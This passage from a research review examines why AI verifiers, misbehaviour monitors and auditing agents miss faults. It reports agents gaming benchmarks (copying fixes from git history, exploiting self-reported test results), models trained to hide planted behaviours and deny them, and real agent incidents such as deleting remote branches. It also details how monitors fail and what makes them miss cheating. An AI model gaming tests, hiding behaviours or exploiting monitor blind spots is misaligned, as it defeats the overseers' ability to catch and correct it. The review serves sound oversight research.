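In the red blanket case, the verifier noticed the problem but gave it too little weight, so none of these explanations quite fits. It noted that the agent had not compared prices and called the closing message misleading, but it approved the run because the agent had at least put a red blanket in the cart.

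A test could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. Part of it could follow *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), which checks whether an evaluator prefers a typical-looking image that contradicts the prompt to a less typical one that matches it. The equivalent test for agents would pair a failed run that takes the usual route with a successful run that takes an unusual one.

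| Change to the test | If expectation is the cause | If trust in the agent is the cause | If a habit of saying "yes" is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed run looks less like a normal success, with the same mistake in it | Fewer approvals | No change | No change |
| A successful run takes an unusual route | More rejections | No change | No change |
| The agent's closing message admits failure, with the same screenshots | Little change | Fewer approvals | No change |
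| The question becomes "Did the agent fail?" | No change | No change | The verdict reverses |

Andrade and colleagues did not run such a test. Their results are strong evidence that verifiers approve failed work, but only weak evidence that they do so because of what they expect.

### Evaluators tested with planted errors

Agents' natural failures vary in many ways at once, whereas a planted error changes only one thing. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in written answers about pictures and in images made from written prompts. For example, they changed strawberries to raspberries in a description, or moved a knife to the wrong side of a basket. Their benchmark has 4,089 cases and 40 kinds of change. One kind, with 992 cases, consists of harmless changes, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning.

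Four models acted as evaluators: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3.5. The table shows the range across them.

| Way of asking | Errors missed in written answers | Errors missed in images |
|---|---|---|
| Give one overall score | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score several named qualities, such as accuracy and completeness | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Score against a correct reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |
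| Compare with the correct version on named qualities | 12–16% | 18–26% |

Comparing the faulty version directly with a correct one on named qualities worked best, but a monitor rarely has a correct version of the run it is checking. Naming the qualities helped in most cases, while a general marking scale did not. The rows use slightly different definitions of a miss: an unchanged score, a perfect score for the faulty version, or a failure to prefer the correct one.

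The results for harmless changes weaken the case for comparison. Harmless changes to written answers left the evaluators' verdict unaffected in only 12–22% of comparisons, about the same as for real errors. In images, evaluators reacted to harmless changes more often than to errors. Much of the evaluators' apparent skill may therefore be a reaction to any difference, and a monitor that behaved this way would raise many false alarms. Tests that plant misconduct to evaluate a monitor should also plant harmless oddities.

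Khan and colleagues report results by category, not for each of the 40 kinds. When evaluators scored one written answer at a time, they did worst on details that contradicted the picture, such as a wrong object or colour, and on errors of meaning, such as a garment from the wrong culture. In images, they most often missed physical impossibilities, such as a shadow that points towards the light. Clashes of style and unfinished scenes were the easiest to catch. An evaluator could miss an impossible shadow because it assumes shadows fall the normal way or because it cannot work out where the light comes from.

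More reasoning helped evaluators score written answers individually but generally made their comparisons worse. Evaluators sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, as the red blanket verifier did. The researchers had a second model look for such errors in Gemini's explanations, but this recovered only a few more, so in most of the misses the explanation did not mention the error.

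## Monitors that look for misbehaviour in agents' records

Verifiers look for honest mistakes, but a monitor also has to catch an agent that cheats, breaks a rule or does harm. Several studies from 2026 tested models on that job and found many misses, though most of the studies were not designed to test whether expectation was the cause.

### Matched responses with and without misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but only one misbehaves. The monitor reads a request with one response and decides whether the response contains misbehaviour. The benchmark covers three kinds:

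- Safety and permission violations (1,172 responses), such as helping with a harmful request or writing code with a security hole.
- Sycophancy and bias (962 responses), in which a hint such as "I am certain that the answer is D" makes a model abandon an answer it gets right without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876 responses), in which a model exploits a loophole in the way its work is scored. One prompt, for example, tells the model that the system will trust its own report of whether the tests passed.

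Most of the benchmark's responses are answers, reasoning or code, which are easier to read than the log of an agent that has worked for hours.

The researchers tested 22 models, mostly cheap ones from 2025 because monitoring at scale is expensive. Miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and open models generally missed more than proprietary ones. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. The table shows four of the models with three prompts, giving misses first and false alarms second.

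| Monitor | Verdict only | Verdict with quoted evidence | Verdict after labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

No operator could use a monitor that flags a third of harmless records. However, some of these false alarms may come from mislabelling in the benchmark. For harmful questions, the benchmark labels as "harmless" whichever of two responses human raters preferred, and that response may still be harmful.

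### Why the monitors miss cases

A high threshold for flagging explains few of these misses, since the monitors were already flagging so much. Asking for evidence mostly made them more likely to flag. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many cases, but its sensitivity (d′) went from about 1.4 to 1.3, so it became no better at telling good responses from bad. Qwen3-14B was the exception, with fewer misses and slightly fewer false alarms. The threshold may matter more for sycophancy, where DeepSeek-V3, given labelled examples, missed half of the cases and flagged only 9% of the harmless responses.

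Vague instructions are a more likely cause. The verdict-only prompt describes the task as a "safety and integrity audit" of a student's work but never defines misbehaviour. A monitor could reasonably classify a wrong answer to a maths problem as a mistake rather than misconduct, even if the student took the answer from a hint.

Some cases are also hard to judge. The sycophancy set includes competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and a monitor that can't solve the problem may be unable to detect that the hint was wrong. The models also differed in which kinds of misbehaviour they missed most. GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of the safety violations and 18% of the gaming, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% and 10%. That looks more like a difference in ability, or in what each model classifies as misbehaviour, than a shared tendency to label behaviour as normal.

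The monitors' expectations could still have caused some of the misses, but the benchmark cannot show this because the responses in each pair differ in whether they misbehave, not in how typical they look.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 50% of the harmless responses in the gaming set, compared with 29% and 25% in the other two sets. In the gaming set, even the harmless responses answer prompts that contain the loophole, which may have led the monitor to expect cheating. Removing the loophole from the prompt that the monitor sees would test this.

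Other studies point to causes unrelated to expectation. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave monitors the records of 100 real coding sessions, each up to the point where the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitors had to pick out the decision that the user should check. Three models found at least one piece of the right evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of records, but only 42% of the longest third. Length may not explain the whole drop, because longer sessions may also be harder in other ways.

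A monitor also misses anything it isn't given to check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can approve or block actions for the user. *Measuring the Permission Gate* cites Anthropic's report that this classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. The paper's own test, on tasks that left the permitted scope unclear, found a considerably higher miss rate, in particular because the classifier did not check file edits.

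### Training on known misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor trained on misbehaviour that is easy to collect can recognise other kinds. They trained small Qwen3 models on up to 153,581 labelled responses, none of which involved specification gaming. The table gives miss rates for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophantic answers | Gaming in code |
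|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 60% | 43% |
| Insecure code | 0.3% | 71% | 90% |
| Sycophantic answers | 6% | 16% | 15% |
| All of it | 0.4% | 19% | 78% |

Training on insecure code nearly eliminated misses of insecure code but doubled misses of gaming. Training on sycophantic answers seems to have helped everywhere, but the 4-billion-parameter version learned to flag almost everything, which pushed its false alarm rate to between 64% and 93%.

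This is close to the experiment needed to test the third link in the argument. The gaming responses stayed the same, but after training changed what the monitor looked for, it missed more of them. The result fits a prior about what wrongdoing looks like, similar to the one that makes general video detectors miss an illegally parked car. A monitor that has learned that bad code means insecure code may pass code that is secure but cheats. But the training may also have made the model less likely to flag anything. In the 4-billion-parameter version, training on all the data lowered false alarms overall, which suggests that a general drop in flagging explains at least part of the result.

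### Looking for what is distinctive

A monitor that looks for known faults may overlook a new one. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, give an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. Some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's recorded changes, and copied the official fix they found there. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one such command, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem after they described the exploit.

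The first verdict was defensible, even though it looks driven by the model's expectations. Programmers often run `git log`, and the model had not been told that this project's history contained the answer. The second verdict may only show that the model followed the hint, because the researchers did not report whether the warned model would flag harmless uses of the command.

Their tool, Hodoscope, leaves the verdict to a person and uses models only to sort the material. It works as follows:

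1. The user divides agents' records into groups, such as runs by different models on the same benchmark.
2. A language model summarises every action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why.
3. A second model turns each summary into a vector, and software places the vectors on a flat map so that similar actions sit close together.
4. At each point on the map, the software takes the density of one group's actions and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A high value marks something that this group does unusually often.
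5. A person looks at the marked areas and reads the original actions.

The software can also suggest a reading order. It prioritises actions from the marked areas that are far from those already on the list, so the reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

The tool found a new flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for using the project's history, which still contained the original code. After Zhong and colleagues reported this, the maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

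Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. The scores are all consistent with a set of 16 tasks, so each of these models succeeded on two fewer tasks, which could be chance. MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on five fewer and took almost four times as long, which is much stronger evidence that it had been copying.

The researchers measured the saving in review effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a confirmed case of cheating. They used Commit0, the SWE-bench exploit and ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating.

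| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Finding the cheating with Hodoscope therefore meant reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than reading at random. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because this count starts with the group that contains the cheating, and a reviewer would not know which group that was. Comparing groups is the method's main idea, but it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, the cheating formed such a dense cluster that the tool found it almost as quickly without the comparison.

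The method requires no prior assumptions about what misconduct looks like, but it works only if misconduct is more common in one group than in the others. If every model cheats in the same way, the cheating doesn't stand out. A single harmful run may also not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope is therefore suited to finding recurring behaviour, but would be a poor way to find rare cases such as Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts.

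### Expectation in the summaries

Hodoscope's reviewer sees a map made from a language model's summaries, so a mistake in a summary can put an action in the wrong place. Hodoscope prompts the model to use generic wording such as "read lines from a source file", to leave out file paths and the names of libraries and functions, and to infer the agent's motive.

Expectation can easily affect summaries of what an agent did. If an agent copies customer data to an outside server, the summary might be "Copied a file to a server / For backing up project data". The action would then appear among hundreds of real backups. The reviewer could still open the original text with one click, but would have no reason to. Models' descriptions also caused most of the errors on the pictures with swapped roles.

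The summaries did not hide the cheating in the three benchmarks, and on SWE-bench they helped a great deal. But the command there was distinctive, so a generic summary could keep it. The risk of losing the evidence is greater when the only odd detail is a name, a path or an address. A simple check would be to summarise pairs of actions that differ only in such a detail and count how often the two summaries match.

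### When examples of cheating make a monitor worse

Zhong and colleagues also used their findings to improve ordinary monitors. They added six real examples of cheating to a prompt that already asked for a search for cheating, and tested the monitor on complete records from ImpossibleBench. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1.

The strongest monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, did worse when its prompt included the examples. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them, so its misses tripled. The researchers had changed only the prompt, and they suggest that the examples may have fixed the model's attention on particular kinds of cheating.

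This is probably the best evidence from monitors that changing what a monitor expects can make it miss more cheating. The false-alarm rate was the same in both conditions, so a general reluctance to flag cannot explain the extra misses. But the examples may have raised the scores of some honest runs, which would push up the threshold and cause misses even if the model assessed the cheating runs as well as before. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.93, much less than the detection rate fell, which fits that explanation. The researchers tried only one set of examples, and they tested an expectation about what cheating looks like rather than an expectation that nothing is wrong.

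### Fixed signals from a graph of actions

Ordinary software can monitor an agent without any expectations from training. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes LivePlan, a system that turns a coding agent's record into a graph. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows show the order of the actions. An arrow back to an earlier node means that the agent has repeated an action. The software also labels each step as finding the bug, reproducing it, fixing it or testing the fix.

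Fixed rules then check for ten warning signs, including repeating the same steps without progress, spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase, and submitting a fix without testing it. The software checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block the more serious ones. A language model gives advice only after a rule has fired.

On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, LivePlan raised the share of bugs fixed by an agent using DeepSeek-V3 from 22% to 34%. Having a language model check the agent every five steps instead raised it to 29%. In one of those runs, the agent had just opened the file at the exact location of the bug, but the checking model reported that the agent had not found it yet and instructed it to keep looking.

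Fixed rules are particularly good at detecting skipped steps, which models often missed in pictures. A rule that requires a testing phase before submission checks whether that phase is in the record, regardless of what such records usually contain.

However, the rules do not capture what an action means. They were designed to catch wasted effort, and an agent that finds, fixes and tests a bug in the right order could add a security hole without triggering any of them. They can confirm that the agent ran a test, but not that the test checked anything useful. They would also be far too sensitive as alarms for misconduct, because 86% of the unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Pro showed at least one warning sign. Liu and colleagues accept that their list may be incomplete and let users add to it. *Cadence* (2026) argues for having a language model inspect the records instead, because this covers more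 kinds of misbehaviour and does not need new rules for every agent.

Sun and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their software builds a graph of related pieces of evidence, and a language model reads the relevant parts and makes the judgement. For part of their testing, they changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects. For example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct also accepts answers with a similar meaning. All the project's existing tests still passed, so the monitor had to compare the code with its documentation.

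The graph helped all eight models find the changed lines, but it did less to help them understand the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes rose from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1, while its score for explaining them stayed at 0.60. Without the graph, the models' explanation scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Current models therefore still find it hard to understand unfamiliar behaviour in ordinary-looking code, even when they have the documentation.

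### Code with unusual meanings

A monitor that reads code may interpret a familiar name by its usual meaning, even when the code has changed that meaning. In Python, `len` measures length and `print` displays text, but a programmer can swap the two names with a single line. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) placed such swaps before 1,000 real functions. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct continuation and to the usual one, which the swap had made wrong. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong continuation a higher probability. In two older families, GPT-3 and OPT, larger models generally favoured it more strongly. When chat models had to choose between the two versions, GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time.

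Those models are long out of date, and newer ones do much better on short programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of a small programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. Another replaced the usual symbols with unfamiliar ones. The second version is a useful control because the model still has to follow new rules, but the symbols have no old meaning to overcome.

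The researchers wrote the rules in two formats. Depending on the format, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 41% or 63% with exchanged symbols, but only to 84% or 95% with unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the old meanings caused most of its errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 97% or 98% with exchanged symbols, but on computer-generated programs with a median of almost 800 lines, its accuracy fell from 69% to 26% or 39%.

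The latest follow-up is closer to a monitor's task. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 32 billion parameters only whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. They paired each of 491 valid programs with five broken versions.

On short programs written by people, the control had the larger effect this time. Unfamiliar symbols lowered accuracy by a median of 32 points, and exchanged symbols lowered it by 19. Most of these models seem to have trouble with any new rules, whether or not they conflict with old ones. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the strongest, still showed the earlier pattern, losing 22 or 27 points with exchanged symbols and 1 or 10 with unfamiliar ones. Old meanings may therefore matter most in models that are otherwise good at following rules.

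The most common error on these short programs was to pass a broken one. Five-sixths of the programs were broken, so even an unbiased model would make mostly this error, and the pattern doesn't by itself show a bias towards "normal". On programs translated by a language model, 85% of DeepSeek-Qwen 32B's errors were of this kind, only slightly above the 83% of programs that were broken.

Agents have little reason to swap plus and minus, but redefining names is a normal part of programming, and some popular Python libraries do it. An agent's script might define a function called `backup` that also deletes the original files. A monitor that reads only the line where the agent calls the function could easily mistake the call for an ordinary backup. Running the script in a sealed test environment and showing the monitor which files changed would avoid the problem.

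### A paired test for monitors

There appears to be no published test that pairs typical-looking and unusual-looking agent actions of equal severity. Such a test would not be hard to build, since it needs harmful actions that look routine and real incidents provide many examples. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes trying to change the structure of a live database and deleting a project's remote branches after misreading an instruction. Both are ordinary operations, but the agent should not have carried them out there.

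Each case would have four versions, for example:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | The nightly backup script copies a customer file to the company's server | The nightly backup script copies it to an outside server |
| Looks unusual | The agent writes a one-off script that copies the file to the company's server | The agent writes a one-off script that copies it to an outside server |

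The tester can confirm that the two harmful versions have the same result by running both in a test environment and checking that the same file arrives at the same address. People who know what to look for should also find the address equally easy to spot in both, so that the routine version isn't harder to read.

Interpreting the misses requires the harmless versions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that look unusual and 60% of those that look routine. If it also flags 10% of the harmless unusual actions and 1% of the harmless routine ones, its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes harmful from harmless actions, is about 2.6 in both settings. The monitor distinguishes them equally well but is readier to flag anything unusual. If its false-alarm rate is instead 1% in both settings, d′ is about 3.6 for the unusual actions and 2.6 for the routine ones, so the routine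 appearance has made the monitor worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

The two scripts still differ in wording, so a second experiment should keep the harmful action identical and change only what comes before it. The action would follow a hundred ordinary backups in one record and unrelated work of the same length in the other. If the monitor missed the action more often after the backups, that would be strong evidence that it had formed an expectation from the record, as models seemed to do with the odd cell in a regular grid.

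The tester should then ask the monitor, in a separate run, where the agent sent the file. If the monitor had called the action normal, its answer would show whether it had misread the address or given it too little weight.

About 200 pairs would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, if the monitor's verdicts differ within about a quarter of the pairs. The tester should also place some of the harmful records in a large batch of ordinary ones. A monitor that reads each record separately should give the same verdicts there, but one that reads many records together might start to expect only routine work and miss more of the harmful records, as the radiologists missed more cancers when nearly every scan was normal.

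## Auditors that investigate another model

A monitor reviews a record it is given, whereas an auditor creates much of its own evidence by choosing what to ask the model under investigation, which tools to use and which leads to follow. Like a monitor, an auditor can misread evidence because of what it expects, but it can also look in the wrong place and never collect the evidence.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behaviour, so models that deny what they do are a harder test.

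### Finding a planted behaviour

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models of this harder kind, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a stricter method for half of each group.

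The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
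| Raw text for the target to continue, in large batches | 58.0% |
| The target writing the user's messages, in large batches | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the target's replies, in large batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of another auditing tool's conversations | 30.9% |
| A copy of each reply steered towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. The target's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training.

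### Why the investigators failed

A tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Some agents didn't gather the evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the one-at-a-time text-completion tool, the agent never used it. This failure is little evidence about whether expectations shape what agents report, and adding a helper model to write the prompts largely fixes the problem.

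Other agents had the evidence but misread it. One target becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The summaries described its growing enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Sycophancy is among the best-known faults of language models, so the agents may have applied a familiar label to an unfamiliar behaviour. They may also have confused the two because a very enthusiastic reply often flatters the user. The study does not separate these explanations.

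The summaries also changed what agents looked for. The summaries came from Petri, an auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, agents used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. With the summaries, agents found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 without them. They found a habit of deferring to users more often with the summaries, in 41 runs compared with 17.

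The targets and the agent were the same in both conditions, so the summaries caused the loss on animal welfare. They may have given the agent a false lead, but an agent that asks a third as many questions will also find less, whatever it expects. This lead came from a tool, and the three causes that Sheshadri and colleagues give for the gap do not include an agent sticking to its own first idea.

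A separate audit gives a clearer sign of an auditor relying on its own prior. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a model with odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had read invented documents about an Oxford study that described these habits as ones wrongly preferred by reward models, which score answers during training. The agents had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these errors.

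The documents were in the target's pretraining text, the general text it had learned from first. Agents that could search only this text did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the agents had a "strong prior" that misalignment comes from later training, and mainly searched there when they could. The result fits this interpretation of the agents' searches, but the researchers did not vary the prior itself, and a larger collection may also be harder to search.

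### Models that describe another model's internals

An auditor can also consult an explainer model, which describes in words what the target model's internal vectors represent. The description might reveal something the target never states, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. But the explainer is itself a language model, and it could write a plausible description from its own knowledge, much as models invented descriptions of images they never received.

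Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied altered pictures.) They first used an existing test for explainers, made up of questions about simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target's input. An explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when it read the target's vectors. The ordinary Llama model also averaged 64% when it was given the input text instead. With Ministral 8B, the explainer averaged 61%, and the ordinary model given the text averaged 68%.

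The explainer may still have read the vectors, but we can't tell from its score on this test. In another control, the researchers trained a model to rebuild the input text from the vectors, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. Llama again averaged 64%, which suggests that an explainer could succeed by using the vectors only to recover text the auditor already has.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of people who do not exist. The explainer had never seen the biographies, so it needed the target's vectors to learn the facts. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with each name. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, they invented both the names and the answers. The table averages the results for six facts, such as country of origin and favourite food.

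| Facts the target had learned | Explainer with the target's vectors | Ordinary model with the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Matching stereotypes | 32.7% | 15.2% |
| Shuffled | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Invented names and answers | 0% | 0% |

The explainer did reasonably well only when it could guess the answer from the name. Its lead over the text-only model in the first row may come partly from its training to give short answers, since a long reply could be cut off before stating the fact. When it read a target trained on shuffled facts, its answers were prior-driven in the sense used for monitors, matching the original stereotypes more closely than they matched what the target had learned.

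A low score could also mean that the facts were not in the vectors the explainer received. Li and colleagues therefore reversed the test, teaching the invented facts to the explainer but not to the target. A faithful explainer should then have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the kind of fact. Each kind had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target's knowledge.

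### Newer explainers

These experiments used small models and methods that researchers have since improved. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) revised the training of activation oracles, explainers that answer questions about a model's vectors. The changes made the oracles easier to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that if an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one gives more accurate results and a more useful measure of confidence.

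The natural language autoencoder, the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no question. It trains two models together:

1. The verbaliser receives one of the target's internal vectors, *h*, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector, *ĥ*, that should match the original.
3. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

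Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that unprompted descriptions are stronger evidence than answers to questions. An oracle asked whether the target thinks the user is Russian could make a plausible guess from the question, but a verbaliser gets no question to guess from.

They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the target uses. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one vector, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model uses, at least in this toy case.

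In the audit of the model with the Oxford documents, agents with the new explainer found the root cause even without access to training data. The explainer's training text did not include the documents, but the researchers had started it as a copy of the target, so it may already have contained information about the study. Explainers for a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the explanations also depended on the vectors. An auditor who only wants to find the cause can use information from either the copied model or the vectors. The source matters if the auditor wants to claim that the target was thinking about reward models when it wrote a particular word.

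The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, whether or not it is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked descriptions from four released explainers against the text the target was reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For a passage about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explainer correctly indicated that the text was giving somebody's real name, but made up details, including the name "Kristopher Ellis". An unsupported claim could sometimes reflect something the target had inferred, but that is unlikely to explain a wrong name.

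Some of these inventions may come from how training starts. The verbaliser first learns from Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes replacing these with implausible guesses, or with ones that express a love of Carthage. According to Lek and colleagues, this line of work found that different starting points gave similar reconstruction accuracy, even though the descriptions differed in plausibility. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that training has removed the verbaliser's initial assumptions.

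### Comparing explanations with guesses

A description can contain many false claims and still carry information about the particular vector. To measure this, Lek and colleagues gave a reader model either the right description or one from a very similar text with a different answer. For "Alice lent Bob a book", the mismatched description might come from "Bob lent Alice a book". The measure is:

separation = log(probability of the correct answer with the matched description ÷ probability with the mismatched one)

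A description that mentions only a loan of a book scores zero. During training, the average score rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, so the matched description eventually made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as likely as the mismatched one did. The descriptions therefore do depend on the vectors, even though they include invented details. Lek and colleagues also propose a different training reward, Flow-NLA, which kept most of this gain while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

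Mismatched cases also help show when a correct answer could be luck. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used explainers to look for secret words that researchers had trained into models. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models whose secret was some other word. Finding "book" in the description of the model whose secret is "book" is therefore weak evidence that the explainer detected it.

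The result of a text-only control depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate with descriptions of its own vectors than with the text, so the descriptions did more than repeat the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with the descriptions. An auditor that already has a strong model to read the text might therefore gain little from the explainer's descriptions.

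*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on naturally occurring behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min", and almost stopped making the mistake when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. It was given the transcript, either alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's vectors, including an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. This result is particularly credible because the four researchers had helped develop two of the tools.

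They also revisited four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used explanations to find the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models, whose training data predated the paper, only a description of the behaviour and asked each for five possible causes. The table shows how often one of the first three guesses matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
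|---|---|---|
| Answering an English prompt in Russian | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a wrong result from a calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Choosing a rhyme before writing the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer after working out the right one | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The published causes may well be right, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported them with other evidence. For instance, they traced the Russian replies to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts but not the answers. But an auditor could have thought of these causes without the explainer. Its descriptions might still help an auditor choose between guesses, though they did not help Opus 4.8 predict the effects of edits.

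The tools may be more useful for behaviours that researchers have planted, because the planted idea often stands out as something absent from the prompt. Tools that read or change the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on *AuditBench*'s easiest targets, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on targets with the stricter training against confession.

### A report written without the evidence

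The same control would work for a whole audit. A second copy of the auditor would receive the same instructions and case description, but no access to the target or the tools, and would still have to write a report. If its report reaches the same conclusion as the real one, the real report does not show that the auditor used its evidence.

All the set-ups in *AuditBench* let the agent chat with the target, so the success rates do not show how often ten guesses would be right without any investigation. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and deferring to users, are faults that anyone would put on a list. Suppose, purely for illustration, that blind guessing succeeded 20% of the time. The share of the remaining cases that an investigation solved would be:

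(success rate − blind rate) / (1 − blind rate)

This gives 19% for chat alone and 48% for the best tool. Guessing cannot easily explain the difference between the tools, because every agent had ten guesses at the same 14 behaviours.

Matching reports do not prove that the auditor ignored the evidence. A careful look and a good guess can agree, as they can with X-rays of healthy lungs. The control is therefore most informative when few people would guess the planted behaviour, such as defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

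If the reports differ, and repeated runs with the same evidence agree with one another, the evidence probably changed the auditor's conclusion. The change may be for the worse. Targets steered towards "honesty" often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted time on these false leads.

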